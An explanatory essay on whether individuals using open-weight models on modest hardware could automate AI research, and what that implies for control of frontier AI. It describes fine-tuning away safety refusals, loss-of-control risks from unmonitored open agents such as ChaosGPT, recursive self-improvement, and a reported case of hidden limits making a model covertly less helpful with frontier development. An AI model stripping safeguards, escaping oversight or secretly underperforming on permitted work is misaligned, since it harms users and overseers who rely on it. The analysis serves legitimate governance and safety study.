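# Open-weight models, modest hardware and automated AI research: could individuals do it, and what would it mean for control of frontier AI?

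## Open weights, hardware and automated research: what the question involves

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Automated AI research is the use of AI agents to choose, code, run and interpret experiments aimed at improving AI systems, with little or no human direction. An agent is a program in which a model acts on a computer step by step toward a goal. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, mostly keep the parameters private. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell access to closed models, which customers can use only through a service. Other developers, such as DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, publish models for download. A person with one graphics card can therefore own a working model and set it to do AI research. Whether such research could matter, and how much it would reduce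 the control that large laboratories and governments now hold, depends largely on how much computing power the work needs and on what control means.

### What a download contains

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Setting them through training takes a lot of computing power, but the finished weights are just a file. Anyone who has the file and a machine with enough memory can run the model in private. The developer of a closed model can log requests, refuse some of them, suspend an account or withdraw the model, but a developer has none of these powers over a copy of the weights on someone else's machine.

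Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so users cannot reproduce the model from scratch. A would-be researcher can still alter the finished model.

The usual way to alter an open-weight model is fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new data so that its weights shift toward new behaviour. Fine-tuning can make a general model better at programming or translation, but it can also remove safeguards. Developers train models to refuse requests such as help with a cyberattack, but the refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so a user can train them away. Özcan and colleagues judge the cost and effort to be minimal. They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a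 model's safety training, and standard evaluations often failed to flag the changes. Licences are a poor barrier. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

A developer also cannot take a release back. It can delete its own download page, but people who already have the file can keep copying and sharing it. If someone discovers a dangerous ability in the model a year later, the developer cannot remove it from those copies.

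### What a research agent does

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them, and analysing the results. A research agent repeats these stages in a loop. It starts with a training script, which is a program that trains a small model, and a record of earlier results. It proposes a change, for example to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. It edits the script, runs it for a fixed time and scores the new model, perhaps on how well it predicts text that was not in its training data. The agent keeps the change if the score improves; otherwise it restores the old version and tries something else. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch is a well-known public program that runs this cycle on a single graphics card.

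Anthropic puts each model it releases through a similar test. Its paper *When AI builds itself* describes giving the company's model, Claude, code that trains a small AI model. Claude has to make the code run as fast as it can while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The results make the models look somewhat more capable than they are, since people set both the goal and the scoring before the task starts.

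Agents had more freedom in a project that Anthropic published in April 2026. They worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents, which shared findings with one another, closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

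These systems have been weaker at deciding what is worth trying than at carrying it out. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, separates the work of research scientists, such as forming hypotheses and setting priorities, from that of research engineers, such as writing code and fixing bugs. It found AI most useful for the engineering. Anthropic has since looked for signs of judgement in Claude, using 129 moments from real work sessions in which a human researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude only what came before the detour, then had another copy of Claude decide whose next step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had gone astray, the figures are better evidence of improvement between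 models than of how a model compares with a person.

### Three uses of computing power

Automated AI research uses computing power, or compute, for three purposes, which arguments about what individuals can do often conflate. Inference compute runs the trained model that acts as the researcher, reading files, reasoning and writing code. Experiment compute is used to test the researcher's ideas by training or evaluating models, many of them small. The final training run then uses whatever worked to produce a full-size model. Even careful accounting can blur these categories. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their compute. It separates internal inference from inference that serves customers, but it puts both training and evaluation under R&D.

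Modest hardware means what one person can own or rent, from a single gaming graphics card to a server with eight data-centre chips for a few days. It can run any open-weight model that fits in its memory, and it can handle small experiments, but not the final training run of a frontier model. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). Eight chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second perform about 2 × 10^21 FLOP in a week. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a size that the largest models had passed by 2025, would take them about a thousand years.

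The difference in spending is of a similar order. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that serves customers, but at the 2026 rate, the safety project's $18,000 would cover about fifteen seconds of spending. The gap affects the research itself as well as the final run. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a rough remark by the policy analyst Peter Wildeford that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times more compute than the public does. If so, a laboratory would be doing research on a much larger scale than a hobbyist with the same model.

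Researchers and experiments also limit each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for experiments. With C fixed, ten times the labour yields about 3.5 times the progress, and a hundred times the labour yields about 13 times. The shortfall is what people call the compute bottleneck: scarce experiment compute holds research back however many researchers there are. The exponents describe a large laboratory, and they may be wrong for a single machine. The direction of the effect should carry over, though. A downloaded model supplies its owner with labour and adds nothing to C, and if the agent and its experiments share one card they compete for it. The owner could rent a closed model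 as the researcher and keep the card for experiments, but would then be working through a service whose developer can watch and refuse.

### From a tuned script to a successor

"AI that does AI research" covers achievements of very different scale. In the simplest case, an agent tunes a small training script, as in Anthropic's speed test. An experiment can take minutes, and no large training run has to follow. A more ambitious agent improves an existing open model by fine-tuning it, preparing better training data, or writing better software around it. Someone else has already paid for the original training, which is the most expensive part of the work. The most ambitious agent builds a better successor from scratch, which means choosing the design, data and training method and then carrying out the full training run. Experiments also become more expensive at this level, because an idea that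 helps a small model may fail in a large one, and finding out can take a larger run. One person's hardware is enough to tune scripts and do some work on open models, but not nearly enough to train a new frontier model.

AI's share of the work is separate from how hard the work is. Chan and colleagues describe a range from a model that only suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every stage. Toner and colleagues use "full automation" only when AI systems drive the entire process.

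Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. The process is recursive because the successor is better at making the next improvement, so a single improvement, however large, is not enough. Suppose an agent makes a training script three times faster. That is a real gain, but the agent is no better at research than before, and it has already used up one of the easier ideas. For the process to be recursive, the faster training has to produce a better model, and that model has to take over as the researcher. Someone at home could attempt a small version of this by fine-tuning the open model that serves as the agent.

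The idea is old. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would cause an "intelligence explosion". Participants in the 2025 workshop broadly accepted that such compounding is possible but disagreed widely about how likely it is. Chan and colleagues list compute bottlenecks and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work among the factors that could dampen it.

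### Where the large laboratories stand

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have automated AI research end to end, but both have automated much of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and humans supervised the work.

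In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Jungco (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that by mid-August the company's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale or deploy a system. The company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but concedes that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

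Outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

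Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure. A company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and when Tadepalli accounts for this, the share due to AI drops below half. This matters for a person running a downloaded AI researcher on one server, because the more of Anthropic's speed-up came from extra compute, the less of it anyone can reproduce with the model alone.

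### Two kinds of control

Control of the frontier is the ability of a few known parties to decide who builds the most capable systems and how. Control of a capability level is the ability to keep that level out of most hands, even after the frontier has moved past it. A government or laboratory can lose control of a level and still control the frontier, and something close to this happened in 2025. Early that year OpenAI and DeepSeek announced comparable models, OpenAI's closed and DeepSeek's open-weight. After that, nobody could withdraw that level of capability from the public. Özcan and colleagues recount that within months OpenAI and Anthropic released closed models that significantly outperformed their predecessors. DeepSeek soon narrowed the gap again with an update, but closed developers kept the lead.

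The lag between a capability first appearing in any model and its appearing in an open-weight one therefore matters differently for each kind of control. A lag of months can keep the frontier limited to a few developers for as long as they keep advancing. If the concern is a particular ability, such as help with making a pathogen, the same lag only gives people time to prepare before an open-weight model has it.

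Chan and colleagues warn that automated research could concentrate control over AI development in fewer hands by reducing the number of human researchers a laboratory needs. But outside the laboratories, agents that improve open models could shorten those models' lag behind the frontier, or let smaller machines reach a given level of ability. Control over each level of ability would then be lost sooner.

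## The view that research ability will spread beyond the large laboratories

People who expect AI research to spread beyond a few companies rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Some write about open-weight models, others about cheaper training or the limits of regulation. Combined, and at its strongest, the case has five steps:

1. Developers will release open-weight models that can do AI research, a short time after the first closed models can do it.
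2. Individuals will be able to run those models on hardware they own or rent.
3. Run that way, the models will do useful research.
4. Research at small scale will produce gains that matter for highly capable systems.
5. Existing controls watch a few developers and large computing clusters, so they will miss all of this.

### What has happened and what is forecast

Step 1 assumes that a past pattern will continue. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones for years, by about six months according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten). OpenAI announced its automated research intern in September 2026, so the same lag would bring an open-weight equivalent around March 2027. This forecast fails if developers stop releasing the weights of models this capable.

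Step 2 is already true of many models. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes a project by Stanford and the company Together AI to track how much capability people can get from open-weight models on their own computers. It is less certain that models good enough to act as researchers will fit on such machines.

Some direct evidence supports step 3. After Karpathy released autoresearch, the newsletter Latent Space (2026) remarked that "anyone with a GPU [graphics card] can play with this at home". But published tests have often used closed models as the researcher. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, reports a test in which agents had to carry out post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.2%, up from 9.9% for a Claude model about six months older, while existing instruction-tuned models scored 51.1%. Clark, a co-founder of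 Anthropic, expects that within two years a model will be able to autonomously find an open-weight model and improve it for a given task.

A closed model can do this work only while its developer allows it. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had built hidden limits into Claude Fable 5 that made it less effective at helping with frontier model development. According to Willison (2026), the company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic and backed down after an outcry from researchers. Nobody can impose such a limit on weights that someone has already downloaded. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison quotes, wants to "democratize" recursive self-improvement as much as possible.

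Step 4 is the most speculative. It requires that the compute bottleneck not be too severe, and that ideas found on small models keep working on large ones. The Japanese company Sakana AI is betting on something like it. Its stated aim, in *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, is self-improvement that compounds on "national, rather than hyperscale, compute budgets". Heise's *AIs that program themselves* questions whether this would offset the advantage of the largest data centres. Even if it did, a national budget is far beyond one person's means. Success would add states and companies to the frontier, which is a weaker result than step 4 needs.

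Step 5 mixes fact and judgement. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a US reporting rule, since revoked, that applied to training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A week's work on one rented server uses a tiny fraction of that, so a rule of this kind would certainly not cover it. Thresholds are partly meant to exempt small, harmless projects, so whether this is a flaw depends on step 4.

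Alexander rejects the later steps. In 2016 he was among those who objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open. They assumed then that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so anyone with an open model could have been "their own frontier lab". Training turned out to need enormous compute, and Alexander now thinks people can use an open-weight model "but not improve upon it". This is too strong, since fine-tuning can improve a model at a particular task. It is more plausible that people can't improve an open-weight model beyond the frontier.

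If Alexander is right about that, and nothing discovered on a small machine ever helps anyone build a more capable frontier system, the large laboratories would keep control of the frontier. They would still lose control of capability levels, because many people would own agents that can adapt open models to new tasks and remove their safeguards, and regulators would see little of this activity. This weaker conclusion depends only on the other four steps.

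### "Big Compute" and proliferation

Edward Kembery's Cambridge dissertation of July 2024 gives an unusually full account of how control could slip. Kembery calls the assumptions behind most AI governance "Big Compute". On this view, capability depends on the compute used in training, so the dangerous models are high-profile, closed, and trained in data centres too big to hide. Such models would be easier to regulate, because few companies can afford to build them, the size of a training run gives some indication of the model's capabilities in advance, and chips are physical goods that governments can count and withhold. Under the rival "Proliferation" paradigm, models are smaller, easier to modify and easier to train unnoticed. Kembery describes five pathways towards it.

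The small-model pathway depends on training becoming cheaper. Kembery cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves every 8.4 months, which compounds to a reduction of about 140-fold over five years. The estimate's range of 5.3 to 13 months implies a reduction of anywhere from about 25-fold to 2,500-fold. Kembery also uses a projection from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of reaching a given capability falls a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, matching the best models of 2024 in 2029 would cost about as much as a family car. Kembery acknowledges that progress may hit a ceiling before then.

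Hidden models are dangerous models that regulators do not know about. A model may be hidden because it falls below a reporting threshold, because its developer fails to report it, or because it is in a country with laxer rules. Kembery concedes that the more people use a model, the harder it is to hide.

Augmented models gain new abilities after their main training through better prompts, supporting software or a little fine-tuning. Kembery cites a 2023 estimate that some of these gains are about as large as those from 5 to 20 times more training compute, at less than 1% of the cost. Many of the techniques are instructions or short pieces of code, so they spread as easily as text.

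Decentralised computing, which pools chips in many places, was the least developed of the five pathways in 2024. Akash, an online marketplace for computing power, offered 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. But by March 2026 Clark was covering a distributed training run for a 72-billion-parameter model. Open-weight models, the last pathway, make the others cheaper because people don't have to train a model from scratch.

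Automated research could speed this up through what Kembery calls a slipstream effect. If frontier models make AI training more efficient, the compute needed for a dangerous capability could fall quickly for everyone. This would not require step 4, because the large laboratories would do the research. Others would benefit only if the discoveries got out through publication, leaks or independent rediscovery.

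An obvious objection is that efficiency also helps the leaders. A method that lets a hobbyist match last year's model lets a company with a giant cluster build something better than this year's. Kembery does not deny this, and cites other researchers on the leader's advantage, but argues that "frontier" is the wrong image for this kind of risk. Kembery prefers a "high water mark", because every model below that mark is still potentially dangerous, however far ahead the leaders are.

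Older models can also become more capable after release. A reader's comment on *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, an early 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Llama-3-405B, whose weights Meta released in July 2024. By February 2025, anyone could cheaply fine-tune it on a public set of a thousand worked examples to make a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. Nobody could have done this when the model was released, so an evaluation that day would have understated what it could become. The example supports Kembery's point about capability levels, but it doesn't suggest that outsiders are overtaking the leaders, because frontier models had learned to reason first.

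### Precautions that bind only the laboratories

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* is about loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its operator's wishes and that the operator can no longer stop. Research on preventing this usually assumes that whoever runs the system wants to prevent it and will take at least basic precautions. A laboratory might monitor an agent's actions or test a model for deception before using it. Someone who downloads the weights can skip both. The post argues that the resulting danger is at least as severe as the danger inside laboratories, much harder to reduce, and growing fast.

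Few of the control researchers the author talked to in August 2024 shared this worry. Most expected dangerous behaviour to appear first in the more capable closed models, giving the world time to stop open releases before they reached the same level. The author disputes this on several grounds. In early 2025, even Anthropic had promised to publish safety findings only for models it had deployed. Researchers had no agreed standard for what would count as a serious warning. Meta, DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba all favoured open release, and a single developer that continued would make the capability public. No government had committed to stepping in. The author also cites an estimate that open models lag closed ones by about a year, which is very little time to negotiate and enforce a worldwide rule.

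Some of the secrecy has eased since the post appeared. METR's examination of Anthropic gave outsiders a redacted view of a laboratory's internal progress. The point about a single developer does not depend on secrecy and is harder to answer.

The post cites ChaosGPT as evidence that someone might run a powerful agent without precautions. In this April 2023 project, an anonymous developer told a primitive agent to "destroy humanity". It did no serious damage, but it shows that at least one person was willing to try. When weights are open, the risk depends more on the most reckless user than on the typical one.

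The most direct objection is that controlled AI can defend against uncontrolled AI. A safety researcher commenting on the post argued that the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, keep their systems under control even if others do not, because those systems could fend off attacks and compete for resources and research progress. Alexander similarly thinks that a six-month lead would give closed developers time to warn people and prepare, and that the balance would favour defence even afterwards. According to the post, however, once agents can work autonomously and do AI research, a single loss of control anywhere could be catastrophic. The answer depends on the size of the defenders' advantage. That advantage would shrink if research on small machines let outsiders catch up, so the objection partly depends on step 4 being false.

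Another reader noted that defenders' larger clusters make less difference against misuse that needs only a trivial amount of inference, such as getting weapon instructions and a bit of help with laboratory errors. Despite these risks, the author does not want to regulate open models today, and calls open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods. The post is an attempt to find alternatives before the risks become extreme.

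### A new algorithm that needs little compute

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) makes a more radical version of the diffusion argument. He defends an old scenario known as a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with little hardware suddenly builds a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at essentially everything. He expects someone to do this by discovering a different and much more efficient learning algorithm. He does not expect large language models, the text-trained systems behind Claude and DeepSeek's models, ever to reach superintelligence.

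The main evidence is the human brain. Byrnes regards the cortex, its outer layer, as a roughly uniform learning system made of about 100 million repeating units. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet the same design lets people learn farming, science and rocketry. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet. Once someone finds it, training and running a human-level system might take only about one gaming graphics card.

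Byrnes estimates that training would take a thousandth or less of the compute used for language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which the eight-chip server from the earlier calculation would perform in about nine days. Tens of thousands of people and groups could then train a superintelligence from scratch. Byrnes also considers it hopeless to regulate researchers who play with toy models and publish the results.

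This scenario doesn't require open-weight language models or steps 1 and 2, because somebody trains the dangerous system from scratch. Automated research is also optional, since human researchers could make the discovery without an AI agent. Step 4 would be true in an extreme form, because the small experiment could itself produce the highly capable system. A complete ban on open weights would have almost no effect on this scenario, and neither would a rule for large data centres.

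In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander disputes the idea that a new kind of algorithm would favor individuals working in basements. He accepts that one could arrive soon, but expects frontier laboratories to adopt it quickly and run it on the compute they already own. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes well-funded researchers who are also looking for alternatives to ever-larger language models. Early versions of the algorithm would probably be inefficient. If the first one that works needs a thousand times more compute than the brain, the owner of a large cluster can use it long before the owner of a gaming card, and can have it start improving itself.

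Byrnes expects very little time between those two moments. The new approach would look unimpressive until it was almost finished, and then need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further work, spread over at most two years, to reach superintelligence. Language models have improved through a long series of smaller advances, but in a note added in July 2026 Byrnes attributes that pattern, to the extent that it is real, to their dependence on data and compute. The prediction of a short gap is the weakest part of the argument, because the brain is proof that an efficient algorithm exists, but not that the first working copy will be efficient or that the last steps will be quick. Evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, which suggests that partial versions of the algorithm would be useful too.

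Byrnes also expects language models to remain ordinary research tools, like code editors. If they do more and help to find the new algorithm, the large laboratories will have the advantage in that search too, because they can run far more models than an individual can.

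## The view that scale keeps the frontier with large laboratories

Cheaper training lets more people reach a given level of AI capability, but it does not necessarily shrink the large laboratories' lead, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The performance a developer gets for each dollar spent on training rises as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, and by 2021 it cost $5. This has an access effect, which is that more people can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which is that every budget buys more performance, including the largest budgets.

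### A tenfold gain for everyone

Suppose an individual has 1 unit of compute, a laboratory has 100,000, and a new method makes training ten times as efficient for both. The individual can now train a model that used to take 10 units, and the laboratory can train one that would have taken 1,000,000, which nobody could have built before. The table gives the effective compute of each, meaning the amount the original method would have needed for the same result.

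| | Individual | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 100,000 |
| After one tenfold gain | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| After five tenfold gains | 100,000 | 10,000,000,000 |

The ratio stays at 100,000 throughout. The individual needs a 100,000-fold gain to reach the laboratory's starting level. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, assume that hardware and algorithms together improve about 3.9-fold a year. At that rate, the individual would take about eight and a half years. A company with 10,000 units would need only a tenfold gain, which would take about 20 months.

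The example favors the individual because it holds the laboratory's compute fixed, whereas leading laboratories have spent more and more on training. Pilz and colleagues cite a cost of about $4.6 million to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and a reported cost of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. If the laboratory gets ten times the compute along with the new method, the ratio rises to a million.

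The example also assumes that a new method helps both equally, but many methods help large training runs more. An earlier estimate put the efficiency gain in language-model training between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested important innovations from that period on small models. Even after adding others from the literature, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale. Most of the rest seems to come from switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which current language models use. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for big training runs are extrapolations.

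An individual may also learn about a new method late. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this information for GPT-4. According to Pilz and colleagues, new methods now reach outsiders mainly through leaks, independent discovery and people changing jobs.

Data on real models fit this picture. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge and reasoning) came from training compute, progress shared across the field and the developer's own techniques. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The top model's training compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress was equivalent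 to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The data end only months after the first reasoning models were released, so they may understate the importance of newer methods.

### How large the gap is now

A ratio of 100,000 is realistic. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.74 million H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, and Anthropic's to 1.19 million. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. Half of its year-end capacity is about 870,000 H100s, or 109,000 times the capacity of a rented server with eight. OpenAI also has its chips all year, whereas an individual might rent the server for a week.

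The gap in money is wider still. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, about a million times the budget of someone who spends $10,000 on computing in three months, which is a lot for a hobby. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that fourfold rate, Anthropic would be spending ten million times the same hobby budget in another 20 months.

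Spending is a rough measure of a research advantage, since much of it pays for serving customers and prices vary. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter and blamed it mainly on compute bought at short notice. Such compute costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts, so part of the extra spending went on higher prices. But revenue from customers also helps to pay for research, and someone working at home has no comparable income to reinvest. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $17 billion, almost enough to cover its operating expenses, and it has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure.

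### What companies with less compute can do

The record of companies that try to compete with much less compute than the leaders is a useful guide to what an individual could expect. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. Many are Chinese, and many publish open-weight models. To close the gap, they need something that helps them much more than it helps the leaders, because a technique that makes everyone's training equally efficient leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

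They could try to invent better methods faster. DeepSeek, the best example, developed multi-head latent attention (MLA), which shrinks the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of training by trial and error. GRPO compares several answers to the same question, which removes the need for a second model to estimate how well the first should do. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. Scarce compute may even encourage this work. A risky idea that fails in a small training run wastes less money than one that fails in an enormous run, so the leading laboratories have more reason to stick to proven methods.

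The leaders have advantages in research too. Researchers often need a lot of compute to test whether an idea works at scale, and experiments account for most of AI laboratories' compute spending. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models, which DeepSeek then reproduced more cheaply. And because DeepSeek published its methods, richer laboratories can use them too.

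Even R1 was far beyond modest hardware. A rented eight-chip server would need roughly 40 years to match its training compute.

Copying an innovation is easier than inventing it. In 2021 a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. They knew only the outline of its design. Their version scored about 80% on one measure of accuracy, against 90% for the original. Epoch AI estimates that training their version took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which the eight-chip server could now do in five days. So a few people with modest hardware can get near the frontier in a specialised field where frontier models take little compute to train. Catching up is harder with frontier language models, because a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release might still need three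 months for the training run, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime.

Epoch AI thinks companies with a tenth of their larger rivals' compute probably can't fully make up the difference, though it says the evidence is limited and a big breakthrough could change the answer. It thinks poorer companies benefit most from distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, but that this probably only narrows the gap. An individual's gap is about ten thousand times larger than theirs.

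That comparison leaves out the head start an individual gets from an open-weight model. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that using such a model avoids the cost of training one. Downloading it lets an individual start close to the frontier, but does not provide the compute to go past it.

### Better models as researchers

Large laboratories can also assign their AI research to models that outsiders cannot download and sometimes cannot use at all. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview before its launch. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, an article about the company's results, still described Mythos Preview as unreleased.

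Someone who relies on open-weight models therefore has a weaker AI researcher at any given time and can run fewer copies of it. Epoch AI expects the benefit of using the best models for AI research to grow over the next few years. If it does, the leading laboratories could pull further ahead even if the ratio of their compute to others' stayed the same.

Better open models could give hobbyists more research labour, but would leave most of the gap between hobbyists and large laboratories in place. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, a laboratory with 100,000 times a hobbyist's experiment compute would progress about 180 times as fast, even if both had the same amount of research labour. This figure is only a rough guide.

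### Diminishing returns

The best counter-argument is that a large lead in compute may come to matter less. In *Meek Models*, Gundlach and colleagues use a standard formula for how training compute affects loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

loss = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

where C is effective compute and 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can lower. A tenfold gain in efficiency multiplies the first term by about 0.7 for everybody. In the example above, the gap in loss between the individual and the laboratory therefore shrinks by 30%, although the ratio of their compute has not changed. A leader who keeps investing more can widen the gap for a time. Gundlach and colleagues compare a fixed budget of $1,000 with one that grows about 3.6-fold a year, and on their main figures the gap peaks after a little over three years and then closes.

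Their own data are less clear. The best models available at a fixed, low price have been catching up with the best models overall, but the gap between models of a fixed size and the leaders seems to be constant or growing. The researchers are also unsure whether the argument holds for models that learn from their own trial and error, because such models can go beyond imitating human text.

Two models with similar loss can also differ greatly in what they can do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, shows that whether this gap closes depends on whether the measure of capability has a ceiling. It compares two hypothetical software engineers. One gives a model tasks of a few hours and wants them done correctly. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so models with less compute eventually do about as well as those with more. The other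 wants to hand over longer and longer projects. Project length has no ceiling, so the model with more compute can stay ahead indefinitely. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

In chess, for example, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so extra compute makes no difference to someone who only wants to beat humans, though it can still make a difference against another chess program.

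AI research probably resembles the second engineer's work more than the first's, because useful research projects have no obvious limit on length or difficulty. If so, diminishing returns do not threaten the large laboratories' control of the frontier, though a slowdown in their spending might. The leaders are planning infrastructure that costs far more than their current profits, but Epoch AI judges in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

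### Capability levels below the frontier

The same argument gives little reason to expect that a particular capability can be kept out of most people's hands. Under the access effect, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability keeps falling as long as efficiency improves. Mertens and colleagues measured this decline for a low level of capability, a score of 15% on MMLU-Pro after adjusting for guessing. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach that score fell 50-fold in roughly two years. When they included small developers, it fell almost 8,000-fold.

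Some dangerous abilities require a model to reach a fixed level of performance, such as reliably guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that restricting someone's compute delays them from gaining such abilities but does not prevent it.

Control of the frontier also depends on whether the leading laboratories keep advancing. Suppose they stopped at 100,000 units of effective compute because they judged anything stronger to be unsafe. The performance effect would end there, but the access effect would continue for everyone else. At the rate given earlier, the company with 10,000 units would catch up in about 20 months, long before the individual. The first challenge to a pause would therefore come from mid-sized companies and states, unless a developer published the weights. The individual would then not have to wait.

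### How good a cheap new method would have to be

The individual in the example would need a method more than 100,000 times as efficient as the laboratory's to overtake it by training a model from scratch. By the estimate above, the whole field improved efficiency 22,000-fold in eleven years, and Gundlach and colleagues could find less than 100-fold of that at small scale. An agent that tunes training scripts on one graphics card is very unlikely to achieve the gain the individual would need.

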